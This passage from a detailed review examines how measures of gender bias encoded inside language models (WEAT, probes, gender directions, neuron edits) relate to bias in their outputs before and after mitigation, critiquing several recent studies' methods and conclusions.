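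compression = bits needed without the representations ÷ bits needed with the probe

A value of 1 means that the representations are no help, and higher values mean that gender is easier to extract.

#### Information that the model may not use

A probe learns to find gender whether or not the model uses it. Orgad and colleagues ran the probe on biographies with RoBERTa and with a copy whose weights were random. The random copy had learned nothing, yet its compression was 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of a version trained to predict occupations.

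The likely reason is that the biographies contain words like "she" and "husband", and even random calculations preserve some information about the input that a probe can detect. When the researchers instead hid the pronouns and probed the vectors for job titles, compression in the random copy fell to 0.83, so the probe did not help. A probe can therefore detect information that comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

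To find out whether a model uses the gender information it encodes, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) did this with an LSTM, an older type of language model, in which gender information was concentrated in a small part of the input embeddings. Changing the bias in these embeddings changed the bias in a downstream task. Unlike a correlation or a probe result, this is evidence of a causal link, though only for the input embeddings of that model.

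### Knowing that most nurses are women

Even information that a model uses is not necessarily bias. Orgad and Belinkov note that women make up over 90 per cent of the nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies that many of these studies use. A model needs some record of such facts to answer questions about who works in a profession. WEAT would count an accurate record as bias, because its ideal is an effect size of zero.

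A model becomes unfair when it applies a statistic about a group to a person it doesn't fit. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) tests for this with pairs of sentences, such as "The nurse is playing tennis" and "The woman is playing tennis". The second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, even if most nurses are women. A model that labels the second as following from the first has wrongly inferred the nurse's gender from her or his occupation.

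The test also separates stereotyped errors from other errors. If a model answers that the nurse cannot be a woman, the answer is wrong but doesn't follow the stereotype. Anantaprayoon and colleagues count an answer as biased only if the error matches the stereotype, or if the job has no stereotype and the model still infers a gender.

Two models could have identical vectors for "nurse" and give different answers here, because only one has learned when the statistic is relevant. WEAT, a projection or a probe for gender would give both models the same score. The knowledge still creates a risk, since later training could teach a model to rely on it. Experiments are needed to determine whether models with stronger internal associations usually treat people less fairly.

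### Early comparisons with behaviour

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran the first large comparison because so many researchers assumed that measures of what a model encodes predict its output. They counted 34 papers published in a little over a year that used WEAT or its sentence version.

They trained word embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and measured their bias with WEAT. They then trained a separate system on the embeddings for one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, the pronoun task in the WinoBias sentences, where a biased system does better when "he" is the physician than when "she" is. The second was detecting hate speech in tweets, where a biased system does better on tweets about one gender than about the other.

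The team made hundreds of models whose embeddings had different amounts of bias. They strengthened or weakened the stereotypes by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart in the embeddings after training.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between bias in the embeddings, as measured by WEAT, and bias in the task that held across tasks, methods and languages. The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec, where more bias in the embeddings went with a moderately larger performance gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. For hate speech detection in English, the two kinds of bias were positively correlated under one method of changing the bias in the embeddings and negatively correlated under the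 other. They concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in reducing bias.

#### Contextual models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias measures across 19 models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For gender, the correlations between a contextual version of WEAT and four measures of toxicity or sentiment ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. A measure based on token probabilities had a correlation of 0.54 with one of the four, but a negative correlation with another. StereoSet scores had a correlation of −0.32 with stereotypes in the text that the models generated.

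The study's way of summarising bias could hide a real link. For each model, Cao and colleagues calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then correlated these variances. A model biased against women and one biased against men can have the same variance, so the comparison leaves out the direction of the bias.

Delobelle and colleagues trained five BERT-type models to predict occupations from Bias in Bios and compared the resulting bias with several internal and probability-based measures. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the task, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could not have confirmed even a fairly strong relationship. Its results on templates are more informative because they show that the internal measures did not agree even with one another.

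### Probing the task's own data

Orgad and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault, rather than the idea that what a model encodes is linked to its output. WEAT compares general word lists that may have little to do with the task. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the model's vectors for the same texts on which they measured its task output, and compared versions of RoBERTa that they had trained on different data.

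For coreference, a straight line based on compression accounted for 78 to 84 per cent of the variation (R²) in seven of the ten bias measures, and for 22 per cent or less in the other three. A line based on the contextual version of WEAT never accounted for more than 36 per cent.

The high R² values depend on a fairly easy distinction between two groups of models. Two of the four training sets included extra copies of the sentences with the genders swapped. Models trained on those two sets had an average compression of about 1.5 and an average gap of about 2.4 points between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. For models trained on the other two sets, the averages were about 2.0 and 7 points. Any measure that separates these two groups will have a high R², even if it can't rank the models within each group.

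#### When bias returns

For occupation prediction, compression accounted for at most 35 per cent of the variation in any bias measure. Orgad and colleagues then froze each language model and retrained only its last layer, the classifier that turns a vector into a job, on the original data. The table shows how closely the gap between women and men in each job followed the share of women in that job, where 0 means no link:

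| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies seemed to cut the bias by more than half, but most of that bias returned with the new classifier, so the improvement had mainly been in the last layer. In a further experiment, the team trained only a classifier on the balanced data, and bias on the same measure was just 0.15 even though RoBERTa was unchanged.

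After retraining, the versions with higher compression tended to show more bias, and compression accounted for up to 57 per cent of the variation. Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a way to detect superficial mitigation. But in their table, the version without gendered words had less than half the compression of the version with fewer biographies, and the two ended up with almost the same bias. Retraining on biased data also shows how a model could behave given its representations, but a model that nobody retrains may never behave that way.

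#### The same probe on other data

The follow-up by Orgad and Belinkov repeated the comparison for occupation prediction but ran the probe on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies. For one bias measure, R² fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and none of the other measures showed a link either. The 0.567 was the highest value after retraining, and R² for the same measure was only 0.20 before retraining.

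The new data may also have changed what the probe was trained to predict. In the earlier study, the probe on biographies predicted a particular person's gender, while the probe on WinoBias predicted a job's stereotypical gender. If the follow-up did the same, it compared two kinds of information as well as two sets of texts. Either way, a probe result from one dataset is weak evidence of a model's behaviour on another.

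### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao pointed out that the original study of word embeddings often tested the embeddings and the tasks for different stereotypes. For example, one of the WEAT lists contrasts mathematics with the arts, but WinoBias is about jobs. They took new word lists from the task data. For WinoBias, they used its jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets, and tweets about women or men. For each comparison, they then trained 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

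The table combines their results with those of Cao and colleagues, who had tried a similar approach with non-toxic and toxic words in place of pleasant and unpleasant ones. All the figures are correlations for gender.

| Study | Task | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katô and Miyao | Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao | Detecting hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
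| Cao and colleagues | Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Cao and colleagues | Detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Cao and colleagues | Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 |

For coreference, matching the lists raised the correlation from almost zero to very strong. Matching worked equally well for fastText, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had thought might be less predictable because it builds words from fragments. But the moderate correlation they had found for word2vec with the original lists did not reappear.

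Katô and Miyao also used an expanded version of the matched lists to add or remove bias in the embeddings. Moving "secretary" away from "she" directly changes both the WEAT score and the information that a coreference system uses. The strong correlation is therefore good evidence that those vectors influence the task, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank models that had not been altered in this way. A coreference system built on an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 0.1 in its F1 score.

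The results for hate speech detection were different. Katô and Miyao suggest that word associations are too simple for this task, because a tweet that contains a hateful word is not necessarily hateful. A classifier has to judge the whole tweet, while WEAT tests only individual words. In coreference, the system has to link a pronoun to a job, which is very close to the association that WEAT measures.

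### How much of the disagreement comes from mismatched tests

Mismatched tests explain most of the disagreement about coreference. In both word embeddings and RoBERTa, internal measures predicted the bias well when they used the same jobs or sentences as the task, but WEAT predicted it poorly when the jobs or sentences differed. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Cao and colleagues' result of 0.91 for generated text is impressive, but it comes from only 12 models because the others were unsuited to generating text.

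Occupation prediction falls in between. The probe found a link only when it used the task's own data, and even then it missed most of the variation before retraining, partly because the last layer can add or hide bias. That part of the gap is a real difference between what the model encodes and what it outputs, so choosing better words or texts would not close it.

A closely matched internal test also loses much of its practical appeal. Researchers hoped to measure a model once and predict its bias in many uses. If each use needs its own word lists or labelled texts, testing the task directly would often take no more effort. An internal measure is still useful for checking whether lower bias in the output came with a change inside the model.

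### Probes and step-by-step reasoning

Most of these studies used word embeddings or BERT-generation models, with a separately trained classifier for each task. Current models answer in text and can reason first. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, May 2026) investigated whether such reasoning changes how a model represents gender bias. It tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a set of questions about money, such as whether men or women miss bill payments. It put every question into BBQ's three-option format, and "unknown" was always the correct answer on the items it compared.

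Reasoning had mixed effects on the answers. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43 to 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 64 to 95 per cent for Mistral-7B. The results for the Qwen models are unclear because the paper reports inconsistent figures. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" 97 per cent of the time according to the main text, but 55 per cent according to the appendix.

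Pearman and colleagues then trained probes on four layers of three Qwen-family models, with and without reasoning. Most probes predicted the model's choice well. Reasoning made the predictions less accurate for some models and more accurate for another. They conclude that gender bias remains encoded and that reasoning corrects it only superficially.

The probes do not support such a strong conclusion, because they predict which kind of answer the model chose, not gender. According to the paper's appendix, they also read the model's internal state at the answer itself, when the model has already chosen. A model has to represent its choice to give it, so a probe could succeed even if the model had picked its answers at random or reasoning had removed every stereotype from it.

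Agreement can also be high because most of the model's answers are the same. On BBQ, 99.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers in the test data were "unknown", so a probe that always predicted "unknown" would almost never be wrong. The researchers excluded those results, but other results have the same problem. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 74 per cent of the StereoSet test questions. The four probes matched its answers 62 to 87 per cent of the time, so the weakest did worse than always predicting "unknown". This test set had only about 40 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that information may have leaked into the test data from the training data.

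They also measured how strongly parts of the model attend to the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped options. These parts attended more to whichever option the model chose, and roughly equally to both when it answered "unknown", with and without reasoning. Like the probe results, this pattern follows the answer closely and cannot show whether the attention caused the choice.

A more direct test would measure gender in the model's internal state before it answers, then compare the result with what the model writes from the same prompt. Bouchouchi and colleagues come much closer to this design by using identical prompts to measure encoded and expressed bias.

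## Studies that look inside and outside the same model before and after mitigation

Researchers have to measure encoded and expressed bias in the same model, before and after a mitigation, to learn whether the mitigation changes the model's associations or only its wording. Bouchouchi and colleagues did this in a March 2026 paper and concluded that fine-tuning mainly controls what a model writes and leaves gender associations in place. Two other studies of mitigated models seem to contradict each other. One found that some mitigations made gender easier to extract from a model's representations, and the other found that mitigation weakened the links between gender words and job words.

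### The same prompts for both measurements

Bouchouchi and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Gemma (7 billion each). For each neutral prompt, such as "My friend is a nurse", they recorded the model's internal vector and had the model continue the text. Because both measurements used the same prompts, a mismatch between encoded and expressed bias cannot come from a difference in prompts.

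For expressed bias, they combined the professions' scores, each based on 60 completions and running from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female), into the polarisation score:

polarisation = average over the professions of |bias(e) − μ| ÷ (1 + |μ|)

Here μ is the mean of all the professions' scores. If there are only two professions, scoring +0.8 and −0.6, the mean is 0.1 and each profession is 0.7 away from it. Dividing by the greatest possible distance from the mean, here 1.1, keeps the result between 0 and 1. This gives 0.64 for both professions, so the polarisation is 0.64.

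For encoded bias, the researchers first had to find a gender direction in each layer. They took pairs of texts that differ in gender, subtracted the male vector from the female one in each pair, and averaged the differences. They then adjusted this average:

v = Σ⁻¹Δ ÷ ‖Σ⁻¹Δ‖

Δ is the average difference, Σ describes how much the differences vary from pair to pair, and the division scales the result to length 1. Adjusting for this variation gives more weight to the parts of the vector that change consistently with gender. For example, suppose two numbers in the vector vary independently and both differ by 2 on average, but the variance across pairs is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Their weights before scaling are 2 and 0.5, so the first has four times the weight of the second.

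A profession's latent score is its position along this direction, with positive values on the female side. The researchers also calculated a latent polarisation score for the whole set of professions, which rises as the professions spread further apart. Some spread is inevitable, because "nurse" and "electrician" differ in many ways unrelated to gender, so the researchers compared each score with a random reference distribution to show how much spread to expect by chance.

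#### The fine-tuning

The mitigation was supervised fine-tuning on over 12,000 examples with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones. Part of the data came from *GenderAlign* (2024), a collection of short dialogues about gender bias. The instructions for writing its preferred answers call for "an objective and neutral stance".

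Fine-tuning reduced the models' general abilities only slightly, if at all. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed by at most 3.2 points. So the lower bias scores are unlikely to come from a general loss of ability.

### Less bias in the text, slightly less inside

Before fine-tuning, professions had the highest polarisation in all three models, followed by sports. The control topics, such as birth months and diseases, scored much lower. The models made nearly all nurses and secretaries women and nearly all electricians and butchers men.

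Fine-tuning brought the scores for the professions and sports closer to those for the control topics, though less so in Mistral. In Llama, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17.

The internal measurements changed less. Before fine-tuning, "nurse" and "librarian" lay on the female side of Llama's gender direction, and "electrician" and "programmer" lay on the male side. Professions and sports spread further along the direction than the random reference, while the control topics did not. Fine-tuning reduced the spread of professions and sports, but it stayed above the reference. Encoded bias therefore fell but remained measurable, so the paper's title, which states that alignment reduces expressed but not encoded bias, is stronger than the results.

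#### What a score of −0.17 can hide

The electrician score moved about four fifths of the way to zero, but neutral completions count as zero bias, so very different texts can produce the same score. The table shows one set of counts that gives −0.90 and two that give −0.17.

| | Female | Male | Neutral | Score | Male share of gendered completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 54 | 6 | −0.90 | 100% |
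| After, if the model avoids gender | 0 | 10 | 50 | −0.17 | 100% |
| After, if the model balances gender | 20 | 30 | 10 | −0.17 | 60% |

In the second row, every electrician whose gender is given is still a man. In the third row, the model has nearly stopped linking the job to men. Bouchouchi and colleagues describe the completions after fine-tuning as more neutral overall, which fits the second row better. Readers would still see far fewer male electricians than before, so the change is real, but it could come entirely from the model writing "they" more often.

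Some of the paper's example completions suggest that the fine-tuned Llama had also picked up the style of its training data. After "My friend loves boxing", the original model wrote about buying him a gift, while the fine-tuned model wrote about how sports media portray boxing. After a prompt about a person who speaks French, the fine-tuned model began to analyse what the statement implies. Text that comments on a sentence is less likely to need a pronoun than text that continues it.

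### Fourteen professions in order

Bouchouchi and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the professions inside the model with their order in its output. In the original models, the correlation was high from the earliest layers for professions but close to zero for the control topics. By contrast, several earlier studies, which often used different material for the two measurements, found weak correlations.

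The correlation for professions fell only slightly when both measurements came from the fine-tuned model. It was about as high as before when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model's latent scores with the original model's output. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning controls the expression of bias but does not transform what the inner layers encode.

A rank correlation cannot show how strong the encoded associations are, because it would stay the same if every latent score shrank by the same proportion. The latent polarisation score, which does measure their strength, fell.

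The correlation also rests on only 14 professions, so a value of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. It may also reflect little more than a difference between two groups of jobs. If seven of the jobs were stereotypically female and seven stereotypically male, and both measures separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the jobs within each group at random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.75. The results are good evidence that the models encode which jobs are stereotypically female or male, but weaker evidence that the latent score can predict which of two male-dominated jobs will produce more male characters.

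### Removing the gender direction

To test whether the model uses the gender direction when it writes, Bouchouchi and colleagues used directional ablation, which removes the part of every internal vector that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the original vector, v is the gender direction with length 1, and h′ is the vector the model uses instead. If v is (1, 0) and the vector for a prompt about a nurse is (0.3, 0.9), the new vector is (0, 0.9). The change removes the 0.3, which places the prompt on the female side, and keeps the 0.9.

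In the original Llama, ablation cut the polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning did. When the researchers prompted the fine-tuned model for stereotyped descriptions, ablation cut polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11. They conclude that the model uses its encoded associations when it generates text.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but several things could explain a polarisation near zero. The three invented models below each write 60 completions about nurses and 60 about electricians.

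| After ablation, the model writes | Female / male / neutral, nurse | Female / male / neutral, electrician | Mean | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They" for everyone | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 | 0 |
| "He" for everyone | 0 / 60 / 0 | 0 / 60 / 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "She" and "he" equally often | 30 / 30 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third model can still write about both women and men without linking either to a job. The first may have lost the ability to write gendered text, and the second has a strong male default. Bouchouchi and colleagues discuss the ablation results as polarisation scores, which are the same for all three.

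The researchers calculated the direction from pairs of female and male texts, so it captures the difference between female and male wording in general. The loss of gendered text is therefore a serious possibility, since a model may need the same direction to write "she" after "my sister". Testing the ablated model on prompts that state a gender, such as "My sister is an electrician", would show whether it still uses the right pronoun. Ablating random directions as well would measure how much of the drop any disturbance to the model could cause.

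#### When an edit removes "woman" and "she" as well

Work on individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, gives more reason for doubt. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared two kinds of gender prediction in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. The first, which they call factual gender, follows from a word's meaning, as when "she" comes after "The woman is nice, isn't". The second follows only from a stereotype, as when "she" comes after "The nurse is nice, isn't".

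For each kind of prediction, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of components and connections, that reproduced at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. The circuits for stereotypes and for factual gender overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for naming a gender from a stereotype also fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts that contained a pronoun instead.

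When Veloso and Schütze switched off the neurons most responsible for biased predictions, the models also became much worse at predicting factual gender. This damage could go unnoticed on bias benchmarks, because a model that no longer predicts "she" for a nurse appears less biased even if it also no longer predicts "she" for a woman. Veloso and Schütze conclude that switching off neurons is an unreliable way to remove bias.

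Their experiment removed neurons rather than a direction, so it doesn't prove that Bouchouchi and colleagues caused the same damage. But You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, also found that internal edits can change gendered wording itself. They identified separate sets of neurons for feminine, masculine and neutral language in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. When they switched off the sets for two of the three forms and had each model rewrite sentences, the sentences shifted towards the remaining form but kept their meaning. Ablation could likewise push a model towards "they" without changing what it has learned about nurses.

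### When the bias comes back

Bouchouchi and colleagues retested the fine-tuned models with an instruction that asked for stereotyped descriptions. Strong polarisation returned, and scores for individual professions matched or exceeded their original levels. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that fine-tuning had suppressed the bias without erasing it.

The result shows that the models still know the stereotypes. It is weak evidence of what they write by default, because following a request for stereotypes requires only knowing them. The researchers also did not report the original models' results with the same instruction, so the comparison cannot show whether fine-tuning made the models less likely to follow it.

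Knowledge of stereotypes also has good uses, such as recognising a biased job advertisement. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a study of racial bias, warns that suppressing a sensitive concept can make a model worse at detecting bias. A mitigation that erased all knowledge of gender stereotypes might therefore make a model worse at detecting gender bias.

#### English exercises and bedtime stories

Ordinary writing tasks provide better evidence that bias can persist, because nobody asks the model for a stereotype. Bouchouchi and colleagues adapted two such tasks from Lum and colleagues: writing short texts for people learning English and writing bedtime stories. They used the same 14 professions and again collected 60 texts per profession, this time of up to 100 tokens.

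Fine-tuning cut Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in the English exercises but did not reduce expressed bias in the stories. The encoded associations stayed well above the random reference in the exercises and high in the stories. The two tasks therefore differed mainly in how much these associations affected the model's output.

The paper's examples suggest why. When asked for an exercise about a librarian, the original Llama introduced a woman called Emily, while the fine-tuned model explained what librarians do and referred to them as "they". When asked for a bedtime story about a nurse, the original wrote about a woman called Luna and the fine-tuned model wrote about a woman called Emma. An exercise can describe a profession in general, but a story usually needs a main character. Fine-tuning on neutral answers to questions about gender may have taught the model to write neutral explanations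 without changing how it invents characters.

Directional ablation reduced bias in the original model's stories, and also in the fine-tuned model when the instruction asked for stereotypes. The reported conditions do not include ablation of the fine-tuned model with an ordinary story prompt, the case where fine-tuning had failed. The remaining bias in those stories therefore probably depends on the gender direction, but this has not been tested.

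#### Parts of the network that control declining

If mitigation mostly controls expression, some parts of a model should have more effect on whether it names a gender than on which gender it names. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, found components that may work this way. They compared three models' internal responses to ambiguous BBQ questions that the models correctly answered with "can't answer" against their responses to questions that got a biased answer. They then switched off the components that best separated the two groups of questions. These components made up less than 2 per cent of each model's parameters.

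The targeted edit cut Llama 3 8B's share of "can't answer" responses to gender questions from 83 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Switching off randomly chosen components, distributed the same way across the network, lowered it only to 80 per cent. In Mistral 7B, the targeted edit cut the share from 73 to 5 per cent. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent, so the edited models were avoiding the "can't answer" option.

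This fits the idea that a small part of a model can control how often it declines to answer. But the accuracy score counts only "can't answer" as correct, so it doesn't separate stereotyped guesses from guesses against the stereotype. The models needed these components to decline, but we can't tell from the results what associations were left once they stopped declining.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* describes a different mismatch, in models that take images. The models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but some or most of the models called these workers male when they had to choose. The paper attributes the mismatch to alignment masking what the models encode. But a base model already showed the same pattern and alignment made it stronger, so alignment can't be the only cause.

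### Better benchmark scores with more gender encoded

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compares four kinds of mitigation in versions of BERT and RoBERTa, where Bouchouchi and colleagues tested one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed for gender in the vectors the models produced for biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They scored each probe by compression, which rises as gender becomes easier to extract.

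The researchers tested four mitigations. The first, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), changes the gendered words in a model's training text to weaken stereotyped links. The second was a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one pattern. They tested each of these both during a model's original training and as extra training afterwards. The other two were a small add-on trained with CDA and a technique that removes gender-related components from the vectors.

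They checked the mitigations with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and DiFair, three benchmarks that have the models fill in or compare words. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on the other two. The StereoSet score used here combines a lack of stereotyping with a preference for sensible sentences, and DiFair measures neutrality in sentences that give no sign of gender.

| Model | Mitigation | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair | Compression, last layer |
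|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 23.47 |
| BERT-base | Dropout, afterwards | 57.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 24.63 |
| BERT-large | None | 55.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 23.08 |
| BERT-large | CDA, afterwards | 56.9 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 20.34 |
| BERT-large | CDA, original training | 53.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 11.98 |

In BERT-base, extra dropout improved all three benchmark scores, but gender became slightly easier to extract. Compression, the measure of how easily gender can be extracted, rose by only about 5 per cent, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report no margin of error for the increase. The result is better evidence that extra dropout failed to remove gender information than that it added any.

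The two versions of BERT-large with CDA have almost the same StereoSet and DiFair scores, but compression is 20.34 in one and 11.98 in the other. Someone who saw only those two benchmarks would think the mitigations were equally effective, although CDA during the original training removed far more gender information from the last layer.

#### Gender information and gender bias

The probe predicts the gender of the person in a biography, which the text often makes clear. A model could represent this information without associating nurses with women, or lose some of it and keep the stereotype. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar treat gender information as bias when it is much easier to extract from the trained model than from an untrained copy, because a system for screening applicants could misuse it. Their score therefore measures this risk and is not directly comparable with the latent score for neutral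 prompts about nurses.

Their measure of output is also narrower than the one Bouchouchi and colleagues used, because all three benchmarks use word or sentence probabilities instead of generated text.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also trained the models to predict people's occupations, without trying to reduce bias. The gender information in the models fell sharply, often below the level in a copy that started untrained and went through the same training. They suggest that much of the remaining bias may be in the classifier added for the task. The experiment also makes the results for Llama harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on unrelated text might have slightly reduced its encoded associations too. Bouchouchi and colleagues would have needed to compare against a model fine-tuned on such text to tell how much of the drop came from the mitigation.

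### Weaker links between gender and job words

In a paper that appeared online in April 2026, Nizhnichenkov and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about what mitigation does inside a model. They compared BERT-large with a version that uses CDA, and Llama 2 7B with its chat version. They measured the cosine similarity between gender words and job words in each model's last layer.

They then compared the similarities for female words with those for male words, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70 per cent of the female similarities and 44 per cent of the male ones are below a certain value, and no other value gives a larger gap, D is 0.26. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

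| Model | Jobs | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Human resources | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT-large | Plumber | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2, words in the same sentence | Stereotypically male | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2, words in the same sentence | Stereotypically female | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, words in different sentences | Stereotypically male | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2, words in different sentences | Stereotypically female | 0.049 | 0.084 |

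The gap between female and male words narrowed in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it widened and became statistically significant, though it remained small. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues conclude that successful mitigation produces more balanced representations.

A smaller D does not always mean a weaker stereotype, because D ignores the direction of the difference. In the original BERT-large, "plumber" was closer to "female" than to "male", the opposite of the stereotype. Mitigation removed most of that difference, but this hardly counts as weakening the stereotype that plumbers are men. In the original Llama 2, female words were also closer to stereotypically male jobs when both were in the same sentence.

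Another problem with comparing the two Llama models is that the changes in D could come from any part of the chat version's extensive training to be helpful and safe. Reducing gender bias was at most a small part of that training. The sentences given to Llama 2 also state the person's gender, as in "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter.", so the similarity between the two words depends on how the model represents that statement as well as on any stereotype.

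The researchers did not measure bias in the models' output, and they write that later studies should connect the internal changes to behaviour. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) did examine both the internal associations and the written text of the same two Llama models, using seven categories of stereotypes about women. The chat version's associations and text matched most closely, with a correlation of 0.55. The original version gave less consistent results.

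A closer match does not necessarily mean more bias, because the chat model might follow the prompts better and so produce text that reflects its associations more clearly. But the chat model's female-aligned scores ranged from 60 to 100 per cent across the categories, so it is questionable to treat it simply as the mitigated version.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the mitigation they tested and in what they measured, both inside and outside the model.

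| Study | Mitigation | Measured inside | Measured outside | Change inside | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchouchi and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Position of neutral prompts on a gender direction | Gender in generated text | Slightly less bias | Less bias, except in stories |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | Dropout afterwards, BERT-base | A person's gender in a biography | Word and sentence probabilities | Slightly more gender information | Better on all three tests |
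| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | CDA in original training, BERT-large | A person's gender in a biography | Word and sentence probabilities | Much less gender information | Better on all three tests |
| Nizhnichenkov and colleagues | CDA or chat training | Similarity of gender and job words | No bias measure | Mostly smaller gaps | Unknown |

The findings conflict less when compared on the same mitigation. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues found weaker associations in a BERT-large model with CDA, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that CDA during the original training reduced encoded gender the most. The increase in encoded gender came from extra dropout after the original training, which Nizhnichenkov and colleagues did not test.

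Timing may explain why CDA had such different effects on BERT-large. A model trained on changed text from the start has less chance to learn a strong link between jobs and gender. Later training starts with a model that already has the link, and can improve benchmark scores by changing how the model uses it. This is only a tendency, because encoded associations also shrank in Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning and mostly shrank in Llama 2 after chat training.

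The studies also use different standards for success. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues tested whether the gap had shrunk, while Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether associations were still above chance. A mitigation that removes only part of an association meets the first standard but not the second. Both studies found that associations in chat-style models were weaker but still present.

Researchers still disagree about what should count as encoded bias. The word "she" in a biography, the similarity between "woman" and "nurse", and the position of "My friend is a nurse" on a gender direction are different kinds of information, and a mitigation could reduce one without affecting the others. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to apply several mitigations to one model, and each time take all three measurements and sample the model's writing.

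*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) tests whether reducing bias within a model makes its decisions fairer. It often did, but the size of the improvement depended on the model. Standard unlearning, which trains a model to forget a concept, could go too far and produce extreme answers against the stereotype. Changing a model's associations can therefore improve its behaviour, but researchers still need to test its output afterwards.

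### Comparing two stages of output

Some studies that seem to compare encoded and expressed bias measure both from output. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared "intrinsic" bias with bias after prompting in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the pronoun task in WinoBias. It measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities of the two occupations as the next words, and bias after prompting from the answer the model generated to a multiple-choice question. Neither measure uses the model's internal representations, though an appendix briefly explores the models' attention.

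They scored each occupation by taking how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracting how often the model chose it when the pronoun was female. If a model picks the carpenter in 80 per cent of sentences with "he" and 30 per cent with "she", the carpenter's score is 50. The average bias is the mean of these scores, ignoring their signs.

Next-word probabilities and answers to multiple-choice questions agreed closely on which occupations the models linked to women or men, with correlations of at least 0.94, but the amount of bias could still differ considerably. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22.0 in next-word probabilities and 9.9 in multiple-choice answers. As in the study by Bouchouchi and colleagues, a correlation can stay high while the bias shrinks.

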